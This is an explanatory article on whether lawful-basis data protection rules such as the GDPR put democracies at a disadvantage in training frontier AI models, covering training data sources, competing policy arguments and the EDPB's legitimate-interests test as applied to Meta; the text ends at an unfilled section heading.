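# Does lawful-basis data regulation handicap democracies in training frontier AI?

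## What frontier models are trained on and which laws govern it

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including what that person has posted in public. The European Union's version is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a similar text when it left the EU. Under the GDPR and the many laws that other countries have modelled on it, an organisation may use personal data only if it has a lawful basis, which is one of a short list of grounds in the statute. The best-known ground is the person's consent.

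The lawful-basis rule matters to AI because developers train their models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it copied from the public web, which contains a lot of personal data. Some companies, politicians and analysts think the rule handicaps democracies. They argue that a European developer has to justify its use of personal data, while rival states, above all China, can order data gathered, pooled and handed over. Others answer that personal data is not what holds the best models back, or that the data in short supply lies elsewhere. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and "handicap" here means a loss of model capability caused by data rules that rival states escape.

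### How developers train a model

A language model begins as a network of billions of numbers, its parameters, with more or less random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs text through the network and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation a little more probable. The text is split into tokens, short chunks that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in its model training notice as common words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. A token averages about four bytes of English text.

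Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar and many facts because both help it predict the next token. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually complete account of building six models, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi attributes most of a model's knowledge to pretraining. Pretraining also takes most of the computing power, or compute. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

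Post-training then turns a text predictor into something people can use. The developer trains the model on worked examples, asks human reviewers to rate its answers, and gives it tasks. Learning from tasks is called reinforcement learning. In the K2 Team's version, the model acts in a software sandbox, queries a search engine or talks to a simulated user. A checking program then scores the outcome, and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success.

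This later stage needs far less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a small open model, used 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 37.5 billion for post-training, which is less than 0.5% as many. The K2 Team used more for its largest model, with 330 billion tokens for the worked examples, but that is still only about 2% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used for pretraining.

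### Where the data come from

Developers used to disclose little about their training sets. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The summaries give little detail, but they show the main sources.

The longest entries in both OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, are for web pages. Both companies use Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages, and add pages collected by their own crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and save their contents. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot and Anthropic's is ClaudeBot. OpenAI says its crawled material dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, and that important sources include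 academic, patent, legal and government sites and "community and general-interest sites". Neither company gives proportions, but the chipmaker NVIDIA does for its own model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Filtered web crawl and synthetic text made from it supplied about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion. The rest included mathematics, Wikipedia, academic papers, legal texts, Reddit posts and code, with 173 billion fresh tokens of code from the software-sharing site GitHub.

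Books reach the training set by several routes. Anthropic includes paper copies, which it calls "acquired physical texts", and has also signed licences with rightsholders. OpenAI calls its agreements partnerships, and some of them give it access to archives that are not on the open web. Both companies also buy or borrow private datasets from other third parties and give almost no detail about them.

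Companies also get training data from their own users. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless the user opts out. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions if the user has chosen to allow it. It also uses feedback that users send in and exchanges it has flagged for breaking its rules. A company that runs a social network can use its users' posts as well.

A growing share of training data is synthetic, meaning that a model or program produces it rather than it coming directly from people. OpenAI made some of Astra's training data with its earlier GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, and the K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. The Korean company Upstage, short of good Korean text, generated 4.5 trillion of the 19.7 trillion tokens described in its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Developers also commission tasks for reinforcement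 learning. OpenAI says that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

The amount of personal data varies widely across these sources, from chatbot conversations, which can be intensely personal, to synthetic algebra problems, which contain none. Web pages fall in between. Anthropic says that it does not look for information about particular people, but that the data it gathers will incidentally include names, contact details and biographical facts. Developers rarely want the personal data on a web page for their own sake, but they cannot easily collect the page without them. OpenAI says that it filters its data to reduce personal information, but this does not remove all of it.

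Outsiders can check little about what frontier models are trained on. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers do not say which edition of Common Crawl they used and that none names the websites it crawls.

### How much data

Most exact token counts come from developers who release their models for anyone to download. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI pretrained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used 20 trillion for Nemotron 3 Ultra and assembled a corpus of 25 trillion for the smaller *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The largest recent figures come from China, where *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 32 trillion tokens for one model and 33 trillion for another, drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers.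 OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "more than 10 trillion", the highest range on the EU's form, so their totals could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion.

These counts are only roughly comparable because each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and some cut more finely than others. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a model with a strong emphasis on Korean, reports 12.5 trillion training tokens and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers tested. Two models whose counts differ by a fifth may therefore have trained on the same amount of text.

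Fifteen trillion tokens, at four bytes each, come to about 60 terabytes. That is roughly the text of a hundred million novels, and it would fit on three large hard disks. Pictures and sound take up much more space. OpenAI reports over a billion images for Astra, and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

### Who each body of law protects

Suppose a local newspaper in Porto runs a web page about a dentist who has won a chess tournament, and a crawler copies it. Data protection law gives the dentist rights because the page describes an identifiable living person. Copyright law gives rights to the newspaper or the journalist, whichever owns the article. As the website's owner, the newspaper may also forbid automated copying in its terms of use, which is a matter of contract, and may use a text file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages.

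Copyright and data protection law apply separately to training data, so a developer can comply with one and break the other. People often group both under "data access", though much of the public argument about data access concerns copyright. A developer that licenses a newspaper article has settled the copyright but still needs a lawful basis for using personal information about the people it names. A physics textbook is protected by copyright but contains little personal data. A recent US federal court judgment has no copyright, but it names the parties, so data protection law can still apply. The GDPR does not cover dead people, while copyright in a novelist's books lasts for decades after the novelist's death.

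Developers cite compliance with robots.txt for more than one purpose, which adds to the confusion. In its EU summary, OpenAI lists it as a way of respecting copyright owners who have opted out of text mining. In its training notice, Anthropic lists it among its steps to limit the effect on people's privacy. It may well do both, but the site's owner writes the file, and people whose personal data appears on the site can't edit it. Similarly, when Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude, it sued as the site's operator. The people who wrote the comments, and the people they wrote about, were not parties to the case.

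Even the EU's training summaries focus more on copyright than on data protection. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the summaries should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The summary form has sections on rights reservations and illegal content, but no question about the developer's lawful basis for using personal data.

### Which lawful bases fit a scraped page

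The GDPR's Article 6 offers six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that brings together the EU's national regulators, lists in *Process personal data lawfully*:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation on the organisation
- a task in the public interest under EU or national law
- the protection of someone's vital interests
- the organisation's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests or rights override them

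Processing personal data requires only one lawful basis. Article 6 of the UK GDPR, in its 2022 text, lists the same six bases as the EU's GDPR. In 2025 Parliament added a seventh for a short list of purposes, which includes preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people but not training AI models.

Most of the lawful bases do not ordinarily cover scraped web pages. The developer has no contract with the people who appear on them, no statute requires it to train a chatbot, and nobody's life depends on its copying the pages. A private company building a commercial product is also not ordinarily carrying out a public task. The two remaining bases are consent and legitimate interests. Consent must be free, specific and informed, so the developer would have to find and ask everyone who appears on billions of pages, most of whom it could not identify. Consent is workable only where the developer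 already has a relationship with the person, as it does with its own users, whom it can ask on a settings page.

For scraped data, developers rely almost entirely on legitimate interests as their lawful basis. In December 2024, *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called it the "sole available lawful basis" under current practices, and only for developers who can pass a three-part test of purpose, necessity and balance. The ICO also expects developers to justify scraping over other ways of collecting data. The claim that lawful-basis rules hold back frontier training is therefore mostly about how strictly regulators apply that test.

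### Which countries have such a law

Democracies regulate personal data in different ways. The EU and the UK each have their own version of the GDPR. Brazil's general data protection law, in force since 2020, lists ten lawful bases, including consent and legitimate interests. South Korea built its Personal Information Protection Act around consent, but its regulator accepted in 2024 that developers may rely on legitimate interests for publicly available data. In Japan, a business must specify its purpose and make it known, but it does not have to choose a lawful basis from a list before collecting ordinary personal data. It needs consent mainly for sensitive information, for uses beyond the stated purpose and for passing data to others.

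The United States, home to the strongest models, has no general federal privacy law as of late 2026. Federal statutes cover particular fields, such as health records and children's data online, and about twenty states have passed broader laws, starting with California. These state laws mostly give residents rights to see, delete or stop the sale of their data. They do not require companies to have a lawful basis before using personal data, and they generally exclude information that is already public, such as a dentist's web page.

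China, like Europe and unlike the United States, has a statute that requires a legal ground for using personal data. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) has been in force since November 2021, though its list of grounds differs from the GDPR's. The requirement therefore does not separate democracies from China in the way the handicap argument might suggest.

### Where the model is trained and where the people are

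The GDPR can apply to US developers. If an organisation has an establishment in the EU, the law covers processing connected with that establishment's activities, wherever the computers are. It also applies to organisations with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. DataGuidance, a legal research service, considers the UK version of the GDPR likely to apply whenever training data include personal data about people in the UK.

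OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas, but the EU summary lists a Dublin company, OpenAI Ireland, as the provider, and the training text has "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. An Irish company is legally responsible for the personal data of people in the EU, the UK and Switzerland. It sends those data to servers in the United States under contract terms that the European Commission has approved, or to countries whose data protection the Commission has judged adequate.

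Copyright, by contrast, depends chiefly on where the copying takes place. A developer that moves its training from Paris to Texas largely exchanges European copyright law for American, but it does not escape the GDPR in the same way as long as it keeps a European office and European customers. The GDPR also protects people regardless of nationality, so a French developer that scrapes a page about a dentist in Ohio has duties to that dentist that an American rival with no European business would not have.

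On paper, the GDPR also covers Chinese developers if they offer their models to Europeans. The AI Act likewise applies to developers who offer models in the EU, and its effect is already visible. In August 2026 AIAL could find a published training summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December its running audit, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also listed summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, with DeepSeek's earning a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Enforcing a GDPR order against a developer with no office or assets in Europe is a good deal harder than getting it to publish a summary.

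## Three views of whether the rules hold democracies back

OpenAI and much of European business think that rules on training data hold democracies back, or soon could. Others attribute Europe's weak showing in AI to money, market size and a shortage of talent, and some of them think clear data rules help its companies. Some people who study China's data policy think the debate is about the wrong data.

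### The rules are a handicap

The bluntest version comes from OpenAI (2025), a fifteen-page submission sent to the White House in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. American developers train on books, articles and web pages they have not licensed by relying on fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying, especially where the copier makes something new. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers are unlikely to respect any democracy's copyright law and probably have all the same material already. On this argument, if American courts or legislators narrowed fair use, American developers would lose the material and Chinese developers would keep it. Authors and publishers would gain little, because their work would still be used to train models. If Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and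 Americans lose fair use, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released its R1 model, which OpenAI took as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. OpenAI also listed data first among the resources that an authoritarian state can marshal quickly, before energy, engineers and money. It cited the EU as a warning, because European law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining. In OpenAI's view, this makes the supply of training material unpredictable and hurts small newcomers most.

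All of these legal complaints concern copyright. The opt-out that OpenAI objects to is a copyright rule, and OpenAI's summary of the submission puts the data question under "a copyright strategy". OpenAI raises privacy as a reason to distrust DeepSeek, which it says must hand over user data when the Chinese government demands it, but not as something that holds American companies back. A developer could get everything OpenAI asked for and still need a lawful basis to use the page about the dentist in Porto.

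Replacing "fair use" with "legitimate interests" in OpenAI's argument gives the complaint about lawful-basis rules, that a strict regulator takes personal data away from European developers while Chinese ones go on using it. But OpenAI's reason for thinking that China escapes the rule does not carry over. A Chinese developer may be able to ignore American copyright, but it is still subject to its own country's PIPL. Anyone who borrows the argument therefore needs separate evidence that the PIPL restricts a company in Hangzhou less than the GDPR restricts one in Paris.

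*The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) is the main source for the complaint about data protection itself. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy, wrote the report after the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked him in 2023 to examine Europe's economic prospects. Among the ways he says regulation stops young technology companies from growing, he lists limits on storing and processing data, which are expensive to comply with and "hinder the creation of large, integrated data sets for training AI models". He writes that the United States leaves private companies to build vast data sets, while China can use its central institutions to pool data. European companies can neither build nor pool data on the same scale.

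Much of Draghi's complaint is about fragmentation. National authorities interpret and enforce the GDPR differently, and some governments add their own requirements, a practice known as gold-plating. A company that wants one training set for all of Europe has to work out what each country will accept. In his clearest example, member states have unevenly taken up the GDPR's options for using patient data in health research, so drug companies cannot draw on large numbers of existing electronic records.

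In the second part of the report, Draghi says he thinks "winner takes most" dynamics already prevail in AI, so a company that hesitates for a year over its legal position may never catch up. A rule can therefore do lasting damage even if it forbids nothing. A year later, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) applied this argument to scraped data, saying that training takes vast amounts of public web data and that legal uncertainty over its use causes costly delays. He cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% relative to American ones, and he counted 40 large foundation models produced in the United States the year before, 15 in China and three in the EU.

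Draghi wants a simpler GDPR that every member state applies in the same way. He does not ask Europe to give up lawful-basis rules, and he writes that these changes should not lower consumer standards.

Legal uncertainty can lead a developer to forgo data that the law, properly read, would let it use. A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to do the balancing before it trains, but a regulator or court may disagree with the result years later. By then the data have shaped billions of parameters, and nobody can simply delete one person's contribution from them. A careful company may therefore leave out doubtful material, or wait. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives this version of the complaint some scholarly support, concluding that significant legal uncertainty over the basis for training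 "has hindered European AI development".

CERRE also explains that complying with the GDPR takes a larger share of a small company's budget, because most of the cost barely grows with company size. Suppose that assessing a training set and defending the assessment costs €1 million. That is 0.02% of the budget for a company that spends €5 billion a year on its models, but 20% for a start-up with €5 million. The European AI Forum (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of start-ups. Its members object to the lack of a clear legal basis for AI training and to differing national rules on impact assessments.

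CERRE is more cautious than a quotation about hindered development might suggest. Its starting hypothesis is that data protection and AI are not inherently in conflict, since users and developers often want the same thing. Speakers of a small language, for example, get a better translator if the training data include more of their language. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the members that gave the project support or input, although CERRE says that the views are the authors' alone. CERRE also welcomes a modest remedy, a proposed amendment that would write legitimate interests for AI development into the GDPR. Member states opposed the amendment in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

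OpenAI, Draghi and CERRE make different comparisons, which are easy to combine by mistake. OpenAI compares the United States with China and fears a loss that would follow if American law changed. Draghi compares the EU with both. CERRE compares Europe as it is with a Europe whose rules are clearer. Draghi's comparison doesn't fit well with the idea that democracies as such are at a disadvantage, because the United States, which he most often presents as the winner, is a democracy with no general lawful-basis rule. If he is right, the countries at a disadvantage are those that chose GDPR-style rules and applied them badly.

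### Europe's weakness has other causes

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor known for her work on how EU rules spread abroad, disputes the underlying belief that strict digital regulation must come at the expense of innovation. She accepts that Europe has a problem, noting in the online magazine ProMarket that only three EU companies made the top twenty of *Forbes*'s 2023 list of the largest technology companies, against eleven American ones. But she thinks critics are wrong to blame regulation for it.

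Bradford's first explanation is the size of the market a young company can reach. When Amazon began as an online bookshop, it could sell English-language books across the United States, while a European bookseller faced a continent divided by language and national laws. Her second explanation is funding. European start-ups can often raise their first funds at home, but they struggle in later, larger rounds and turn to American investors. American venture capital draws on university endowments and pension funds, which have been freer than their European counterparts to take risks. According to *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, The Regulatory Review's summary of her article, she also stresses that EU start-ups rely heavily on bank loans, and banks are warier than venture capitalists of a company that may fail.

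Founders whose companies fail have a harder time starting another in Europe, where many bankruptcy laws favour creditors and failure carries more shame. The United States has also been better at attracting foreign talent. Bradford cites a study by the National Foundation for American Policy in which 55% of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder, or 64% counting the children of immigrants. Labour law also matters, because a start-up that cannot easily dismiss people will be careful about whom it hires and what it offers them. California, unlike several EU countries, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, so engineers there move between companies and take their know-how with them.

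Bradford attributes the strength of American companies to capital markets, bankruptcy law and immigration rather than to loose rules, so she thinks a strict federal privacy law would not weaken the companies. By the same reasoning, repealing the GDPR would not give Europe a pension fund willing to back a risky AI company.

This matters for frontier models because they are so expensive. Draghi's own figures support Bradford's argument. In 2023 investors put an estimated $8 billion of venture capital into AI in the EU, against $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. A European developer with an eighth of the money would train a smaller model even if it had the same data. Draghi names capital, skills and access to a large single market as the most urgent weaknesses in AI, cloud computing and quantum computing, and he treats data rules mainly as part of the last. He and Bradford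 also agree that divergent national rules keep European companies small. They differ mainly on how much weight to give each factor, and on whether looser digital regulation would do much good if the other problems remained.

Timing supports Bradford's argument. Amazon and Google were giants long before the GDPR came into force in 2018, so the GDPR cannot have opened the gap, though it could have widened it. But her article is about the technology industry as a whole, mostly in Europe and the United States. Most of the advantages she describes help a company raise money, hire and expand, whether or not it trains models. Her argument therefore cannot settle whether a particular model is worse because its developer left out a particular kind of data.

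Some critics of EU regulation doubt that the GDPR is the main obstacle. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours open markets, argues in *Why GDPR Reform Isn't Enough* that adjusting the GDPR and the AI Act will not rescue European competitiveness without wider reform of the single market, above all in services. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) criticises the Commission for pressing ahead with deregulation without a rigorous, evidence-based analysis of the expected effects.

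Robin Berjon, a technologist who writes on digital policy, goes further than Bradford and treats data protection as an advantage. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, published in September 2026, Berjon argues that companies invest and trade when they can understand the rules and rely on protections to hold and enforcement to be predictable. Otherwise, the market falls to the biggest companies, which can treat uncertainty as a cost of doing business. Berjon thinks that the GDPR, despite its faults, has moved Europe towards a single market in which a small company can build something without worrying that the rules will soon change.

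He therefore opposes the new legal grounds for AI training that CERRE welcomes. He thinks they would raise new legal questions that only large companies could afford to contest, and that the main winners would be foreign companies that already dominate the market. He also sees little to gain. The Commission's estimate of the administrative savings from all its current simplification packages together is less than €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of EU GDP.

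Berjon also argues that strict rules in a democracy keep its citizens' data out of the hands of rival states. Another part of the Commission's proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, which he warns would free large amounts of advertising data from the GDPR. Data brokers sell such data, and hostile services have used it to track people, including, he writes, American soldiers during the Iran war.

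Berjon and CERRE agree that uncertainty hurts small companies more than large ones, but disagree over whether a new clause would reduce it. CERRE concedes some of Berjon's point, since it criticises the amendment's vague wording and warns that member states could use it to bring back a consent requirement. Berjon's argument doesn't settle whether developers would have access to the text they need. A predictable rule can still prohibit use, and a developer that knows it may not use a body of text is as short of that text as one that is unsure.

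### The scarce data lies elsewhere

Bradford and Berjon mostly argue about companies and markets. A different objection has come from people in Washington who take competition with China over data very seriously. *The People's Republic of Data*, an August 2026 staff brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, says frontier developers have largely exhausted the open web, so public text no longer gives anyone much of an advantage. It places the scarce data inside companies and institutions, in operating records, private and paywalled databases, and measurements from machines and sensors that never reach the internet.

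The clearest case is robotics. A language model can learn how people describe picking up an egg, because people have written about it. Training a robot to pick one up requires data on how hard its fingers pressed, at what angle, and what happened next. Hardly anyone has posted that data, so someone has to produce it by running robots in real workplaces, having people guide them through a task thousands of times, or simulating the movements.

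China has more factories and working robots to record than any other country. As its factories and warehouses install more robots, the staff who wrote the brief expect companies to package and sell the data they capture. Chinese state programmes target these kinds of data. The staff do not say that China has already succeeded. Much of the available data is of poor quality, and China's largest technology companies are reluctant to share data they regard as a competitive advantage. The staff suggest, among other things, that Congress consider a national data strategy and an inventory of the data that federal agencies hold. They do not suggest loosening privacy law.

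If public text is a commodity, as the staff say, having it will not put a developer ahead, but it can still be essential. Electricity gives no car maker an edge because they all have it, yet a car maker whose supply failed would be in serious trouble. Data rules could likewise do harm if they left developers with much less public text than everyone else, and the brief does not examine whether they do.

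A European version of this view is more hopeful about Europe. In an early response to Draghi's report, Bruegel argued that companies could build AI for particular industries by adding their own industrial data to an openly available pretrained model. That takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Draghi's report also recommends pooling data from European companies in ten sectors, including car making, energy and drug discovery, with protection from competition law so that rivals can cooperate. In his 2025 speech, Draghi said that European companies hold more than half the world market for industrial automation, although only about 10% of manufacturers used AI in 2024. On this view, Europe may hold much of the scarce data even though it has few frontier developers.

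Lawful-basis rules have little to do with most of this data. Readings from a turbine or a welding robot do not usually identify anyone, and they stay out of training sets because the owner wants to protect a trade secret or because nobody else can read the format. The main exceptions are patient records, as Draghi's complaint about health research shows, and logs that reveal how a particular driver or warehouse worker behaves. It is also unclear how much this data matters for frontier models. Torque readings from a car plant might make a Chinese robot more dexterous than an American one without making a Chinese chatbot any better at law or mathematics.

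### What a handicap would require

For lawful-basis rules to amount to a handicap, four things have to be true together:

- The rules remove data. Developers in democracies leave material out, or get it later or at greater cost, because of data protection law.
- Rivals keep that data. Developers in China or another rival state train on the same material or its equivalent.
- Models are worse without it. A model that lacks the material is measurably less capable.
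- Nothing replaces it. Other text, licensed data, synthetic data or better training methods cannot make up the loss.

A German forum where people with arthritis compare treatments is full of health information about people who may be identifiable, and a cautious European developer might well exclude it. Excluding it is a handicap only if a Chinese developer has the forum's posts, a model trained without them gives worse answers about arthritis or writes worse German, and medical textbooks, licensed patient surveys or synthetic conversations cannot make up the difference. If any of these conditions fails, the privacy rules have burdened Europe in some other way, perhaps through legal fees, but Europe has not lost capability relative to a rival.

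Draghi's account needs all four conditions to hold, and he argues mainly for two of them, that European rules keep data out of training sets and that companies elsewhere work without the same limits. He treats the harm to models as obvious. CERRE's claim is about rules that delay or deter, so its evidence bears on whether data goes missing. OpenAI says the most about rivals keeping access to data that Americans would lose, but the loss it describes would come from copyright law.

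Berjon comes closest to denying that the rules remove data, since he thinks dependable protection gives European companies more to build on. Bradford attributes Europe's position to capital, scale and talent. She does not examine training data, but her explanation implies that missing data does little or nothing to weaken European models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's staff deny that more public text would put any developer ahead. They do consider industrial data valuable, but their account implies that the main barrier to obtaining it is the companies that own it, not lawful-basis rules.

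Replacement gets the least attention, although two of the arguments touch on it. Bruegel suggests that European companies start from an open pretrained model, which would give them the benefit of web-scale data without collecting any. OpenAI asked the White House for wider access to government-held data, which it said would matter most if changes to copyright law cut off other sources.

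## What data protection law asks of AI developers and what it has stopped

How much data the GDPR keeps out of training sets depends mostly on how regulators apply the three-part test for legitimate interests, and European regulators did not at first agree on how to apply it to AI. In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, asked the EDPB for a common position. The EDPB responded that December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out what national regulators should consider when they judge a company but does not judge any company itself.

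### The test applied to Meta's public posts

Meta wants to train its models on what adults in the EU post publicly on Facebook and Instagram, and on what they type to its AI assistant. It leaves out private messages between friends and the accounts of under-18s. Before starting, Meta has to assess its purpose, whether using the data is necessary, and how its interests weigh against those of the people whose data it uses. It also has to keep a written record that a regulator can inspect.

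Purpose is the easiest requirement to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example that can qualify. Meta's stated aim, an assistant that understands European languages, humour and local references, fits. A vaguer aim would be riskier. In a 2023 dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" might be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of Meta's data processing. Copyright also matters here, because the EDPB says that breaching intellectual property law can make an interest unlawful.

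To meet the necessity test, Meta has to show that training on posts serves the aim and that no less intrusive method would serve it "just as effectively". The EDPB tells regulators to closely examine the amount of personal data involved. The question is then whether Meta could use fewer posts, remove the names, or build the assistant from text that contains no personal data.

The necessity test and the handicap argument both depend on whether the model needs the data. If synthetic text or licensed archives would work as well as the posts, the GDPR rules out the posts and the model loses nothing. If they would not, the developer has a good case that the posts are necessary. In principle, then, data that a model needs can be ruled out only when the regulator balances interests. In practice, developers rarely publish tests of a model with and without a given source, so a regulator has little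 evidence of what a model needs. The EDPB also writes that personal data is unnecessary wherever the purpose is "also possible" without it, and a strict regulator could use that to exclude data that is merely helpful.

The balancing test weighs Meta's interest against those of the people in the posts. The EDPB asks how private the data is, how much of it there is, what could go wrong, and what people could reasonably have expected when they posted. In Meta's favour, the posts are public and their authors have accounts, so Meta can write to them. But someone who posted a holiday photograph in 2011 did not expect it to help train a chatbot, and the EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. Posts also mention people who have no account and will never get a notice.

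A developer that seems likely to fail the balancing test can add safeguards, provided they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collecting the data and training on it, letting anyone opt out without giving a reason, and replacing names and email addresses with invented ones. Meta's eventual approach closely matched these suggestions. It announced its plans in April 2025, told users by email and in its apps, let them object through a form without giving a reason, and began training about six weeks later.

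The dentist in Porto, whose chess win a crawler copied from a newspaper's site, is in a weaker position than a Facebook user because the dentist has no relationship with the developer and probably doesn't know about the copying. The EDPB thinks that scraping on this scale can affect people significantly if the developer takes too few precautions. It suggests that developers exclude sites that object through robots.txt, avoid sites with very sensitive subject matter, limit collection by date, and keep a list of people who opt out. A developer following this advice would skip sites like the German arthritis forum from the previous section.

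The GDPR probably removes the most text from training sets through these precautions. Developers take them long before a regulator gets involved and have no duty to publish what they left out, so nobody can count the missing pages. Developers might also have left out many of the same pages for copyright reasons or because the text was poor.

### Why consent does not work for scraped pages

A developer that relied on consent would not have to balance its interests against those of the people in its data. But to ask everyone who appears on its scraped pages, it would first have to identify them and find out how to reach them, which would mean building a far more intrusive database than the one it wanted permission for.

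People can also withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. A developer relying on consent would then have to stop using the data, but would have no practical way to remove it from a trained model.

Meta could ask its users for consent, as privacy campaigners have long said it should. If it instead relies on legitimate interests and offers an opt-out, it can train on posts from people who do nothing, whose posts would be left out under consent. Most of the network's hundreds of millions of members never open the settings page, so the choice of lawful basis could determine whether most of the text is available for training.

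### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of personal data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, trade union membership or sex life unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. A developer using such data therefore needs an Article 9 exception as well as a lawful basis.

The EDPB left Article 9, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, out of its analysis, but it reminded regulators of a ruling on that ban from the same 2023 Meta case. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at collection, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A large web crawl will almost certainly contain someone's diagnosis or vote. Read literally, the ruling makes crawling the web for training data illegal in Europe unless an exception covers every sensitive item.

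The most promising exception is for data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the Court of Justice reads it narrowly. The person must have intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the information accessible to everyone. Someone's public post about their own diabetes might qualify, but a neighbour's post about it does not.

Regulators have not enforced the literal reading of Article 9 against the large developers. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne adopted a narrower reading, holding that for this kind of training the prohibition applies only once the affected person asks for the data to be removed. It drew on the Court of Justice's case law on search engines, which also collect sensitive pages without looking for them. If other courts disagree, the legal risk to European developers would extend well beyond Facebook posts to the open-web text that makes up much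 of their pretraining data.

### Objection and erasure

When a developer relies on legitimate interests, people have a statutory right to object. However, they must give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the developer can refuse if it shows compelling reasons of its own. The EDPB therefore counts an unconditional opt-out as an extra safeguard.

An objection works best before training starts, because afterwards the person's data may have left traces in the model's parameters. In the EDPB's view, not every model retains such traces, but a developer that claims its model is anonymous must show that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The evidence should include the results of simulated attacks and a record of the measures taken for each source. If the regulator cannot confirm the claim, it may conclude that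 the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance.

A regulator that finds a developer trained a model unlawfully can impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any such order must be proportionate, and the EDPB says regulators may consider whether the developer could retrain. Deleting a frontier model would destroy an enormous investment, which gives a cautious company one more reason to leave out data that may be unlawful to use.

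The legal risk is smaller if the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then stops applying to the model's operation, even if the original training was unlawful. A company that deploys someone else's non-anonymous model should check how the developer got the data, so some of the legal risk passes to European businesses that have not trained a model themselves.

### The extra limit on the largest platforms

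The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, stops a few companies from relying on legitimate interests for some uses of personal data. The Commission has designated seven companies as "gatekeepers": Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs the user's consent to combine personal data from one of its main platforms with personal data from its other services, or to use data from one service in another that it provides separately. The law also allows three other GDPR grounds (legal obligation, vital interests and public task), but they rarely fit AI training.

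The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne court to stop Meta, arguing that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set counts as combining them, which would require consent and make the balancing exercise irrelevant. The court disagreed because it took combining to mean linking data about the same person across services. Meta was putting posts from both networks into an unstructured set without matching a user's Facebook account to their Instagram account.

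That was a preliminary ruling by one national court, and the Court of Justice has not settled the question. If it took the broader view, the limit would affect the companies with the most user data, one of which is Chinese. Mistral, the Paris developer, has no social network, so it would lose nothing.

### What regulators have stopped

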